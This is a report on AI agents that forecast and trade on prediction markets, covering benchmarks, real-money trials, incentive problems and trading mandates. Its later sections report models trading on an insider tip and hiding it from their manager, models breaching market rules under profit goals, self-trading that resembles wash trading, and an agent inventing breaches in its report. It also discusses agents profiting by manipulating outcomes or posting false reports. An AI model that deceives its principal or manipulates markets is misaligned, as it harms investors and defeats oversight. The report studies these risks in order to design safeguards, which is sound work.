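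ForecastBench compares forecasts with the price on the day they are due, which is more accurate than the older price entrants saw. Dominus describes the 442 as scoring worse than the price they were shown, but they were measured against the later price, which is harder to beat. Dominus also estimated what an entrant would score by copying the older price unchanged, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than that.

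The institute has also run its own simple models with and without the market price. On the Brier Index, where always answering 50% earns 50 points, they typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have earned 70.9. These models lacked a full agent's search tools, but the comparison shows how much of a good score on market questions can come from the price itself. In a Financial Times test that Good Judgment describes, an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market-based trackers.

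In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) withheld market prices from the models and controlled what they could read. In September 2026 they chose 150 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi that would close within two weeks and had prices between 10% and 90%. Every two days until the questions closed, they queried four search services and stored the results. After the questions settled, each model read the stored results in chronological order and made a forecast at each step.

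They also checked whether searching afterwards could have replaced this record. For 60 settled questions, they repeated the searches with date filters meant to exclude later pages. The filtered results all but stated the outcome for 92% of the questions on one service, and for 60% and 43% on two others. On the same questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 with the leakiest results and 0.224 with results stored before the outcome.

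The table gives Brier scores for the last forecast before each event, on the 144 questions that had settled.

| Forecaster | With stored search results | Without search |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.176 | – |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 | 0.266 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | 0.260 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | 0.300 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | 0.258 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | 0.279 |

Tao and colleagues did not rank GPT-6.1 Sol because OpenAI released it after the questions had settled, although its score without search gives no sign that its training data included the outcomes. Among the other four models, only Claude Sonnet 5 was clearly behind. The average of the models' forecasts was still less accurate than the market price. Alur and colleagues had found that combining their system's forecast with the price was more accurate than the price alone, but here even a combination weighted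 towards the price was less accurate.

Without search, no model in this test beat a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) reports somewhat better results for four Claude models on settled Polymarket questions. Without search, they scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for always forecasting the overall share of Yes outcomes. Newer versions did no better than older ones. Tao and colleagues' set was harder because they had removed questions whose prices were close to 0 or 100%.

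The models almost matched the market on standard sports contracts but fell behind on questions such as album sales and review scores. To find out why, Tao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the outcomes and had it examine the 111 cases with the largest gaps. In its analysis, public information missing from the search results accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as information the models had misread. One misread contract was on whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. Traffic limits allowed at most 226, but three models put the chance between 43% and 60%, compared with the market's 6%.

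These results cover five models, one batch of questions and searches that the models did not choose. Gu and colleagues used other models' forecasts from Prophet Arena, a benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, and found that some of the models were slightly more accurate than the market. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol beat the price by 0.003 to 0.008 on roughly 900 to 1,100 events each, and GPT-5.5 trailed it by about 0.006. If an advantage of a few thousandths holds up, the forecasts contain real information, but a few leaked answers could also produce an advantage that small.

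### Six agents with $10,000 each

Zhang and colleagues ran Prediction Arena's main trial for 57 days, from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Each agent had a separate Kalshi account and could not borrow, add money or transfer any out. Besides the 15% cap per market and the approved list of tools, the software blocked access to files and the command line. People monitored the runs but did not overrule individual trades.

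The Polymarket accounts ran alongside from February 9, also with real money. The win rate is the share of Kalshi positions held to settlement that made money.

| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Kalshi win rate | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% | −0.09% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% | −1.85% | 18 |
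| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% | −0.42% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% | −2.68% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% | −1.81% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0 |

The agents lost an average of 24.0% on Kalshi over the whole trial. For February 9 to March 9, Zhang and colleagues report average losses of 1.1% on Polymarket and 22.6% on Kalshi. The Kalshi figure looks too high for those dates. The account values in the paper imply an average loss of about 11% after February 14, so the agents would have had to lose at least that much in the five days before. Even a loss of 11% would be ten times the Polymarket loss.

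Fewer trades explain only part of the agents' smaller losses on Polymarket. Together, the six agents made about 51 trades a day on Kalshi and about 17 on Polymarket, but the average loss per trade, as a share of the account, was also about 3.5 times as large on Kalshi. Grok 4.1 Fast traded least on Kalshi but had the worst result, because it made a few large bets that were mostly wrong.

The choice of markets may explain some of the rest. Agents could search all of Polymarket, but on Kalshi they had to choose from a fixed list. Weather markets made up between 71% and 97% of each agent's settled positions on Kalshi, so the Kalshi result is mainly evidence about how these models bet on temperatures and snowfall. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the agents chose better markets on Polymarket or found better prices there.

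The 15% cap did not prevent large losses from related bets, because it applied to each position separately and a group of them could be much larger. The test version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on February 6, after 17 days of correct weather and financial forecasts. On February 11, several related positions settled against it at once, and its account fell from $10,196 to $9,279 in just over five hours.

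### Simulated trading and newer agents

Zhang and colleagues also ran four newer models with pretend money for three days in March. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%. Three days are too few to separate skill from luck. The simulation also filled every order, while orders in the live accounts often failed because nobody was offering to trade at the order's price.

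Cheng, Liu and Long (2026), in *PolyBench*, simulated purchases from recorded Polymarket order books, so larger bets had to take the more expensive offers. Seven models read news and prices collected between February 6 and 12, 2026, and could buy or skip. With bets of up to $10, scaled by the model's stated confidence, two of the seven made money:

| Model | Share of predictions correct | Return on money invested |
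|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | +17.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | +6.2% |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | −9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | −11.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | −17.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | −25.2% |

The more accurate of the two winners earned less, because returns also depend on the prices paid. A few correct bets on unlikely outcomes returned more than 1,000% each, which makes the totals unstable. MiMo's average return per trade was 0.02 times the standard deviation of those returns. Even if it had traded all 5,097 usable markets and every result had been independent, its average would be about 1.4 standard errors above zero (0.02 × √5,097). Luck could produce that result, especially since MiMo was the best of seven models. When Cheng and colleagues raised the maximum bet towards $1,000, both winners' profits shrank sharply because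 the cheap offers ran out.

*LiveTradeBench* (2025) uses live prices for shares and Polymarket contracts to test how 21 models each divide their money among all the assets on offer, instead of making a series of separate bets. The Yes and No sides of a contract count as two assets.

Small trials with real money have produced both gains and losses. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) describes a program that copies trades from Polymarket accounts with good records, and reports that it gained about $44 on 283 simulated purchases and lost about $3 on 20 real ones. Gu and colleagues gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 on Kalshi and had it size its bets by their proportional rule. It filled 236 orders over 26 days in April and May 2026 and finished with $360.67, a gain of 80%. Without its three best and three worst trades the gain was 24%, so a few bets produced much of the profit. The agent skipped contracts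 with ambiguous rules and types of question that language models are known to handle badly. One of the paper's five authors works for Kalshi's research arm.

Companies that build forecasting agents have reported larger sums. According to Hindustan Times, FutureSearch had gained 6% since June 2026 on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the price. The same article describes a developer at Preseen who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is a poor guide to what an agent usually earns.

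### Why accuracy need not bring profit

Prices already reflect most public information, so a forecast can be very accurate and still have no trading value. An agent that submits the market price as its forecast will have an excellent Brier score but no reason to trade, and if it trades anyway, it loses the spread and the fees.

Gu and colleagues state the relation between accuracy and profit exactly. For a yes-or-no contract, let q be the price, p the agent's probability and t the true chance. Under their proportional rule, the agent buys 2(p − q) contracts, or No contracts if the number is negative. Before costs, its expected profit is

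2(p − q)(t − q) = [(t − q)² − (t − p)²] + (p − q)²

The part in square brackets is the agent's advantage over the market in expected Brier score. The last part is the squared difference between the forecast and the price, which is never negative.

A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can therefore make money by disagreeing with it in the right direction. Suppose the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60% and the agent forecasts 90%. The agent's error is three times the market's, so the accuracy part is 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. The disagreement part is 0.16, and the two add up to an expected profit of 8 cents on 0.8 of a contract. In Gu and colleagues' simulations, which assumed that the agent's orders did not move the price, GPT-5.5 earned 16.8% this way with one of its prompts, despite being less accurate than the market.

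The reverse case matters more for a careful agent. Its forecast can be right and still not make money, because the market price is off by too little to cover the spread and the fee, as with the 39% forecast for the bill.

Selling before settlement adds to these costs. Zhang and colleagues note that the spread is often 2 to 5 cents. In their trial, agents closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early, and those exits lost money on average for most models.

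The trader on the other side of a trade may also be better informed than the agent. One question in Tao and colleagues' test asked about an album's first-week sales. The search results contained projections of at most 46,000 units, while the market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%. The album sold 61,000. An agent relying on the projections would have bought the very cheap No contract from traders who probably had better sales data.

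Tao and colleagues tested a simple rule that repeated this mistake by buying $1 of whichever side a model favored whenever its forecast differed from the price by more than five percentage points. Selling at the next step, usually two days later, lost money with all four ranked models because prices tended to move further from the model's forecast. Holding to settlement made the losses smaller. When the researchers showed Gemini 3.8 Flash the prices and let it choose its own trades, its forecasts improved but it made no significant profit.

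An agent's results also depend on the rules that turn its forecasts into trades. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecasts the same and added explicit rules for selecting markets, sizing bets and limiting risk, which improved results in a modest sample of replayed markets. Such rules can keep an agent from wasting an advantage, but it still needs forecasts to identify which side of a contract is underpriced.

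### Profit from inconsistent prices

Some bots make money without forecasting the event, by finding and trading on inconsistent prices, which is called arbitrage. Suppose exactly one of three candidates must win, and Yes contracts on them cost 45, 30 and 20 cents. Buying one of each costs 95 cents and pays a dollar whoever wins. Fees at Polymarket's former 0.04 rate would take about 2.5 cents, leaving a profit of about 2.5 cents.

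Prices can also be inconsistent between two markets, such as one on whether a candidate wins and one on the winning margin. If Yes on "wins" costs 35 cents and No on "wins by at least five points" costs 60, the pair costs 95 cents and always pays at least a dollar, or two dollars if the candidate wins by less than five points.

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) uses completed trades to estimate that traders made about $40 million in profit from these two kinds of arbitrage on Polymarket during the period it studied. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) uses frequent snapshots of the order book for basketball games, so it can also find opportunities that nobody took.

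Arbitrage needs speed and correct arithmetic more than judgment, so an ordinary program can handle much of it. The main danger is an incomplete trade. If a bot buys contracts on the first two candidates but another bot takes the last cheap offer on the third, the first bot is left with an ordinary bet that can lose. Arbitrage between related markets also requires reading both sets of rules carefully, because contracts that look equivalent may settle differently.

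A language model could help to find related contracts, but its judgment that a trade is arbitrage needs checking. In PolyBench, the models labelled each proposed trade with a strategy, and the trades labelled arbitrage lost money for six of the seven models, with losses of up to 35%. Genuine arbitrage locks in its profit at purchase, so most of these trades must have been mislabelled. Before the agent places an order, a few lines of code can check that the prices and fees add up to less than the smallest possible payout.

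## What goal should the agent be given?

A principal can ask an agent for accurate forecasts, as much profit as possible, or profit within a stated mandate. Accuracy is a sensible goal for an agent that only forecasts. For an agent that trades, profit within a mandate is usually closest to what the principal wants, provided the mandate covers everything the principal cares about. Any of these goals can reward behavior the principal does not want.

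### What each goal rewards

Proper scoring rules, such as the log and Brier scores, reward an agent for reporting its true belief, as long as the report does not affect the outcome. They do not measure how useful a forecast is to a trader, and *Beyond Forecasting* cites earlier research finding that optimizing for accuracy could reduce trading returns.

An agent that maximizes its average profit ignores risk. For example, the agent estimated that the contract costing 61 cents with its fee had a 66% chance of paying out. Staking the whole $10,000 account on it gives the highest average profit, about $820, but also a 34% chance of losing everything. The Kelly rule would stake $1,282. A profit goal also leaves out anything that does not appear in the account balance, such as the principal's reputation or harm to other people.

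A mandate adds limits to the profit goal, but the agent might not follow them. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) compares programs that learned by trial and error how to divide money among investments. The mandate limited what they could hold, and the limits changed with market conditions.

| What shaped the program's choices | Share of days in breach of the mandate |
|---|---|
| Returns only (two versions) | 96.2% and 97.9% |
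| Returns, minus a penalty for breaches | 33.4% |
| A training method built around the mandate | 4.8% |
| No training: equal amounts, adjusted to fit the limits | 0% |

Breaching the limits never affected the reward of the programs in the first row, so their training did not discourage it. In the second row, each breach reduces the reward by a penalty, but a program that maximizes its reward will still breach a limit whenever the expected return is greater than the penalty. The untrained rule also earned a better return for the risk it took than any of the programs trained to respect the mandate.

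Training on returns alone also made results less predictable. Across five training runs that differed only in their random starting point, total returns varied by more than 50 percentage points in either direction. With the mandate, they varied by 5 to 9 points. These programs were not language models, so the exact figures are weak evidence of how agents built on language models would behave.

### The incentive to change the outcome

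An agent that holds Yes contracts gains if the event becomes more likely. Each contract pays a dollar, so raising the probability by Δ increases the expected value of N contracts by N × Δ dollars. Interfering with the event is profitable when

N × Δ > cost of interfering

Suppose the agent holds contracts on the bill from the earlier example, and $200 of advertising would raise the bill's chances by 10 percentage points. With 100 contracts, the agent would spend $200 to gain an expected $10. The advertising becomes profitable above 2,000 contracts, since 2,000 × $0.10 = $200. A cap on the agent's position therefore limits its motive to interfere as well as its possible losses.

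For this purpose, the cap has to limit the number of contracts, because the same money buys many more of them when the price is low. At 40 cents, $800 buys 2,000 contracts, and the 10-point rise only covers the cost of the advertising. At 5 cents, $800 buys 16,000 contracts, and the same rise is worth $1,600. The cap should also apply to the combined total of related contracts, since one action can raise the value of all of them.

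A cap on the number of contracts an agent can hold does little to prevent interference that costs almost nothing. If posting a false report costs the agent $1 and adds 10 percentage points to the probability that each contract pays out $1, the report is profitable when the agent holds more than 10 contracts. The agent's goal may also leave out much of the real cost, such as legal penalties that fall on the principal.

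Forecasters scored on accuracy can have the same motive. If the agent has reported a probability p and the true chance is t, its expected Brier score is

t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p²

Once the agent has reported 90%, each 10-point rise in the true chance improves its expected score by 0.08, so it benefits from making its forecast come true even if it owns no contracts.

### Forecasts that affect what they predict

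Sometimes a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. When the AI reports a high probability, readers withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. A market agent could have a similar effect if many people followed its published forecasts or copied its trades.

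Suppose a well-known agent forecasts whether a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target, and people are more willing to contribute when they expect success. If the agent reports a probability of p, the true chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6p. A report is self-consistent if it is still correct after people react to it. Here that requires p = 0.2 + 0.6p, so the only self-consistent report is 50%.

Putting the true chance into the formula for the expected Brier score gives

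(0.2 + 0.6p)(1 − p)² + (0.8 − 0.6p)p² = 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p²

| Report | True chance after the report | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The agent's report affects the outcome, and the only honest report gets the worst score. Extreme reports score better because they move the probability of success away from 50%, where the outcome is hardest to predict. An agent that maximizes its score will therefore report that success is certain or that failure is certain, and either report will be off by 20 percentage points.

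Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Under fairly mild assumptions about how reports affect outcomes, a report between 0 and 100% that gets the best expected score is almost never self-consistent, whichever strictly proper scoring rule the principal uses. For yes-or-no questions scored with the Brier score, they show that if each point of the report moves the true chance by 0.2 points, the best-scoring report can be up to 10 points off. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and found errors of similar importance.

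These results assume a forecaster that knows exactly how people will react and takes full advantage of it. They describe what the scoring rule rewards, not how today's agents behave. Training on past events, as Turtel and colleagues did, does not reward such influence, because the outcomes were fixed before the model made its forecasts.

Self-consistency does not solve every problem either. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better, so the 10% and 90% reports tie for best. A forecaster that optimizes only its score has no reason to prefer the 10% report to the 90% report, which makes a bank run likely.

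### Keeping such forecasts honest

One remedy is to score the agent only on forecasts that nobody acts on. The principal could seal some forecasts at random until after the event, so that they cannot influence anyone. However, the principal then cannot use those forecasts, and they predict what happens when nobody reads the forecast, which may differ from what happens when people do.

Another approach applies to decision markets, in which people trade on what would happen under each of several choices. Suppose a firm runs separate markets on whether a product would succeed if launched in spring or in autumn, then chooses the launch with the more favorable price. A trader can understate the autumn launch's chances without risk, because if the firm chooses spring, no result will show that the autumn forecast was wrong.

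Oesterheld and colleagues cite a proposal by Chen and others that the decision maker choose partly at random. For example, the firm could follow the market 98% of the time and otherwise flip a coin, which gives the less favored date a 1% chance. It then divides each forecast's score by the probability of the choice the forecast was about. If the firm picks the 1% date, it multiplies the scores of forecasts about that date by 100, so a forecast's expected score no longer depends on which date the firm favors. The drawback is that the firm launches on the apparently worse date 1% of the time and has to be ready to make very large payments when it does.

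Changing the scoring rule only partly solves the problem. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that special rules can make the error as small as the principal likes, but these rules might put millions of dollars at stake for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and only cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, proposes a simple class of rules that discourage manipulation, in a model where the principal can also audit.

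A developer can also train the agent to match the true chance that followed its last report, instead of letting it choose the report and the reaction together. In the crowdfunding example, an agent that starts at 90% moves to 74%, 64%, then 59%, and eventually settles at 50%. This method needs many similar events, and the starting point can decide the result. In the bank example, an agent that starts just below 60% ends up at 10%, and one that starts just above 60% ends up at 90%.

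### Limiting how hard the agent pursues its goal

Another option is to keep an imperfect goal but stop the agent from pursuing it to the extreme. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a design, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

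A quantilizer starts from a baseline, such as the orders that experienced human traders would place in the same situation. It ranks these orders by expected profit, keeps the top share q (the top 10% if q = 0.1), and picks one at random, weighted by how common each is in the baseline. A smaller q makes it more like a maximizer, and q = 1 makes it imitate the baseline.

Let D(a) be the chance that the baseline produces order a, and Q(a) the chance that the quantilizer does. Discarding everything but the top share q makes each remaining order at most 1/q times as likely, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm an order does, and is never negative, then

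expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a)

The last sum is the expected harm of ordinary behavior. Suppose one ordinary order in 10,000 does $1 million of damage, an average of $100 per order. The agent's average damage per order is then at most $1,000 with q = 0.1 and at most $10,000 with q = 0.01. If the damaging order also looks the most profitable, a maximizer will send it every time.

The bound depends on how safe the baseline is. If the human traders regularly took reckless risks or manipulated prices, the quantilizer could do so up to 1/q times as often. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly when they choose repeatedly, which is a serious weakness for an agent that trades every few minutes. Suppose some harm requires three unusual orders in a row, each of which an ordinary trader sends 1% of the time. Under the baseline, the sequence has a one-in-a-million chance. A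 quantilizer with q = 0.1 could send each order 10% of the time and so complete the sequence once in a thousand attempts, making the harm 1,000 times as likely instead of at most 10 times. Quantilizing once over complete trading plans restores the original bound, but it requires a baseline of complete plans.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed goals. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximizer learned to fall over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers on the real objective in all three tasks. But only one quantilizer, in the hopping task, clearly did better than plain imitation, and in the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. None of the tasks involved trading. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research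 organization, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### The insider-tip experiment

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn tested what a model would do when profit conflicted with a rule. They had GPT-4 play an investment manager at a fictional firm, under pressure to perform. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger, traded on it, and left the tip out of its report to its manager. The prompt did not tell it to lie. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, notes that how often the model used the tip depended heavily on its instructions, which ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging such trades.

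*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the scenario with seven open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. It varied the instructions from ethical to ruthless and put the models under five kinds of pressure. In some runs a single agent did everything. In others, one agent gathered information, a second recommended a trade, and a third decided and reported to the manager.

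| Share of all runs | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Also hid the tip in the report | 32% | 62% |
| Still hid it when the manager asked directly | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Agents working alone and agents in teams differed in how often they traded on the tip, but those that did trade hid having done so about nine times in ten in both cases. A principal therefore can't count on the agent's own report to reveal a forbidden trade.

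More permissive instructions generally led to more insider trades, but ethical instructions did not reliably prevent them. Under the harshest ("existential") pressure, teams with ethical instructions still traded on the tip and hid it when questioned in 80% of runs. This happened far less often with single agents given the same instructions.

Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty that had nothing to do with insider trading, which cut the teams' rate of lasting deception from 62% to 30%. The rate fell to 15% when they also used a small model trained for honesty to guide each model's answers. These are older models, and an AI judge classified their reports, so the rates may not carry over to the models that traders use now.

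Researchers disagree about what the scenario shows. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) asks whether the model believes it is deceiving a real manager or thinks the user wants it to play a deceptive character. Shkolnikov similarly objects that the prompt supplies the role, the goal and the temptation, so the result does not show that the model has deceptive aims of its own.

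Shkolnikov then ran variations of the scenario with two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Both leaned more towards denying the tip when the manager did not already know about it, by 33 and 13 percentage points on average, though the size of this effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. Telling the models to maximize returns also made them more inclined to hide the tip, even when hiding it would mean losing the gains. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that telling an agent to pursue profit can change its behavior in ways that do not make it more profitable.

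It matters little to a principal whether the aim came from the model or the prompt, because a real market agent also gets its role and goal from a prompt. It matters more whether the model thinks the scenario is fictional, since it might behave differently with real money.

### Newer models with lawful and unlawful goals

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models in a simulated stock market. Each session started with $100,000 and lasted ten days, with three decisions a day. The prompt listed the market's rules, such as a ban on trading after a large price move, and software rejected any order that broke them. Luo and colleagues gave the models one of three goals. The lawful goal was to earn good returns for the risk taken while following all the rules. The second began "Your ONLY goal is maximum profit" and ended "Push every boundary." The third was to make a profit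 "while avoiding detection," and it included a suggestion to look for loopholes.

All three models with enough complete sessions had more orders rejected under the maximum-profit goal than under the lawful one. The instruction to avoid detection had no consistent effect. The models were also told to be either cautious or aggressive, and this made a clear difference:

| Model | Orders rejected, cautious | Orders rejected, aggressive | Sessions with no orders at all |
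|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.2% | 14.6% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable | 9.2% | 13.7% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.0% | 28.8% | 17.2% |

Prices moved differently between the groups, so the wording of the instructions may not explain the whole difference. GPT-6 Astra's rates were also low partly because it seldom traded.

A rejected order does not prove that the model meant to break a rule. Some orders failed because the agent lacked cash, or because the prompt left out information needed to check a rule. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to apply a rule it had. It noted that a share had risen 15.4%, above the 10% limit for trading, but still tried to sell it and stated that the order complied.

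Luo and colleagues also asked models to identify abusive trades in 900 examples, half of them abusive. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of alerts that are correct with the share of abusive trades found, ranged from 60.6% to 70.9%. A simple statistical classifier trained on 900 similar examples scored 89.2%. The models had scored 8 to 18 points higher when the records still had account names that hinted at each trader's role, so part of their apparent skill came from the names. The examples were computer-generated, but the results give little reason to rely on an agent's own judgment of whether a trade is abusive.

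Agents with a lawful goal can also break rules by accident. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose et al., 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two ordinary tasks in a simulated market. Neither model triggered a surveillance alert when asked to buy a set quantity cheaply. When asked to post offers to both buy and sell, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of the 30 sessions that had neither order checks nor a reminder about conduct. Such trades can look like wash trading, in which someone creates a false impression of activity.

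Yet when Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to design a trading schedule that would mislead the market and evade surveillance, it refused in all 240 rounds. So a model that refuses an openly abusive request may still trade in a disorderly way. The refusals come from one model and one wording of the request.

### Writing a mandate the agent can follow

A mandate in plain language leaves the agent to decide what words such as "cautious" mean. *OpenPM* (2026) describes a system that sets numerical limits before trading starts and enforces them in software. A conservative mandate allows at most 5% of the money in any one investment, a balanced one 10%, and an aggressive one 25%. The client can also write a description, such as "a cautious retiree", which a language model converts into similar limits.

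If the model's output is uncertain or the description is contradictory, the system flags the problem and uses the balanced limits. For a cautious client, that default allows twice as much money in one investment as the conservative limits. Using the strictest limits until the client confirms the mandate would be safer.

An agent may keep to limits that are wrong for its owner. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) compares the trading of a group of agents with the risk limits they had declared. It found 97.5% of losses within the declared budgets, no sign that agents took more risk to win back losses, and one breach of a position limit. The test used each agent's own declared limits, so it can't show whether those limits suited the owner. The paper also cautions that following the rules does not guarantee a profit.

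An agent's explanation of how it followed its mandate is an unreliable basis for rewarding it. In *LiveMACE* (2026), a test of agents that trade cryptocurrency, one agent obeyed every rule over 30 steps but left no record of having checked them. Another reported two breaches that did not exist and wrote a coherent account of how it was dealing with them. To know whether an agent stayed within its mandate, a principal has to compare its actual positions with the limits.

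An agent can also follow a mandate too literally. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which an investor tells an agent to put 90% of the money into one company, buy more whenever the price drops sharply, and never sell. The agent then receives a series of disastrous news reports about the company. Selling would break the mandate, but continuing to buy could lose the investor almost everything. The investor can avoid this conflict by stating in the mandate when the agent should stop trading and ask.

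## Which actions is the agent allowed to take, and what enforces the limits?

Principals and brokers limit a market agent in about ten ways, from a list of approved tools to a switch that stops all trading. Pre-trade checks enforce most of these limits. They are ordinary code outside the AI model that inspects each order before it reaches the market and can reject it. Such a check can enforce a numerical limit even when the model has misread its instructions, but the principal has to choose the right things to measure. Order size, for example, can be a poor guide to how much the agent could lose on an order.

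### The kinds of limit

An agent can act only through the tools its software provides, so developers can block an action by leaving out the tool for it. An early list of tools in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* covered viewing accounts, checking prices, and simulating, placing and cancelling orders, but not withdrawing money.

The principal can also restrict which accounts the agent uses and which instruments it trades. A list of what is permitted is safer than a list of what is forbidden, because nobody can foresee every action to forbid. Shajari tested this rule in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) with a trading agent permitted to trade certain shares. An order for Nvidia shares went through. The software refused an options order because options were outside the permitted range, and a new type of derivative trade because the list did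 not mention it.

Several limits cap the amounts the agent can trade or hold. A cap on order size stops a single large mistake, such as confusing contracts with dollars. Another cap keeps any one investment below a set percentage of the account.

Exposure limits apply to the account as a whole. Gross exposure adds up all positions, while net exposure subtracts bets on falling prices from bets on rising ones. If an account owns $12,000 of shares and has borrowed and sold $10,000 of others, its gross exposure is $22,000 and its net exposure is $2,000. A limit on net exposure alone would count only the $2,000, although both positions lose money if the shares the account owns fall and the shares it sold rise.

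A daily loss limit stops new trades once the account has lost a set amount since the morning. A cap on the number of orders guards against loops. For example, an agent that never receives a confirmation might repeat a $100 order every minute and send $6,000 of orders in an hour, each small enough to pass a $500 cap on order size.

The principal can also require a person to approve some orders, and can set a date when the agent's authority expires. Without an expiry date, a forgotten agent may keep trading long after its strategy has stopped making sense.

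A kill switch stops trading at once, but the principal needs to know whether it also cancels open orders and sells positions. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* warns that revoking an agent's access does not automatically cancel its pending or partly filled orders, so a complete kill switch blocks new orders and cancels open ones. Selling every position as well may be a mistake, because a hurried sale can be expensive. In the earlier example of the bill, an immediate sale lost a fifth of the stake.

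### A sample mandate

This mandate is for an agent that trades event contracts with $10,000. The numbers are illustrative.

| Limit | Sample mandate |
|---|---|
| Goal and information | Make a profit on contracts about bills in the US Congress, using only public information and without trying to influence any bill |
| Account | A separate account holding $10,000, with no borrowing and no access to the principal's other accounts |
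| Tools | Read prices, contract rules and news; place and cancel orders; no withdrawals, transfers or changes to settings |
| Instruments | Contracts on whether a bill passes a stage or becomes law, and nothing else |
| Order size | At most $500 including fees, always with a limit price |
| Position share | At most 10% of the account in one market |
| Gross exposure | At most $5,000 at risk in all positions and open orders |
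| Net exposure | At most 2,000 contracts on one bill, after subtracting those that gain from the opposite result |
| Worst loss | At most $750 on all markets about one bill |
| Daily loss | After a loss of $300 in a day, only orders that reduce the worst loss |
| Number of orders | At most 40 a day and 3 a minute |
| Human approval | Required once the day's purchases in one market exceed $250; a request lapses after 30 minutes |
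| Expiry | Authority ends on January 31 unless the principal renews it; unfilled orders lapse at the end of each day |
| Kill switch | The principal can block new orders and cancel open ones at once; a person then decides what to do with the positions |

A pre-trade check cannot enforce the rule in the first row, because an order does not show why the agent sent it. The net exposure limit is 2,000 contracts because advertising for the bill became profitable above that number in the earlier example.

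Suppose the account is worth $10,000 and has $3,000 at risk. That includes 1,000 Yes contracts on whether the Senate will pass the bill, which the agent bought on an earlier day for $560 including fees. The agent now proposes three orders, one after another:

1. Buy 100 Yes contracts on the bill becoming law, at 40 cents.
2. Buy 500 more of the same contracts, at the same price.
3. Buy 700 No contracts on a different bill, at 50 cents.

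The table shows where the account would stand after each order, using the same fee formula as before.

| Check | Limit | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the order | $500 | $41 | $205 | $357 |
| Share of the account in that market | 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| Total at risk | $5,000 | $3,041 | $3,246 | $3,398 |
| Net contracts on the bill | 2,000 | 1,100 | 1,600 | 700 |
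| Worst loss on the bill | $750 | $601 | **$806** | $357 |
| Bought today in that market | $250 without approval | $41 | $246 | **$357** |
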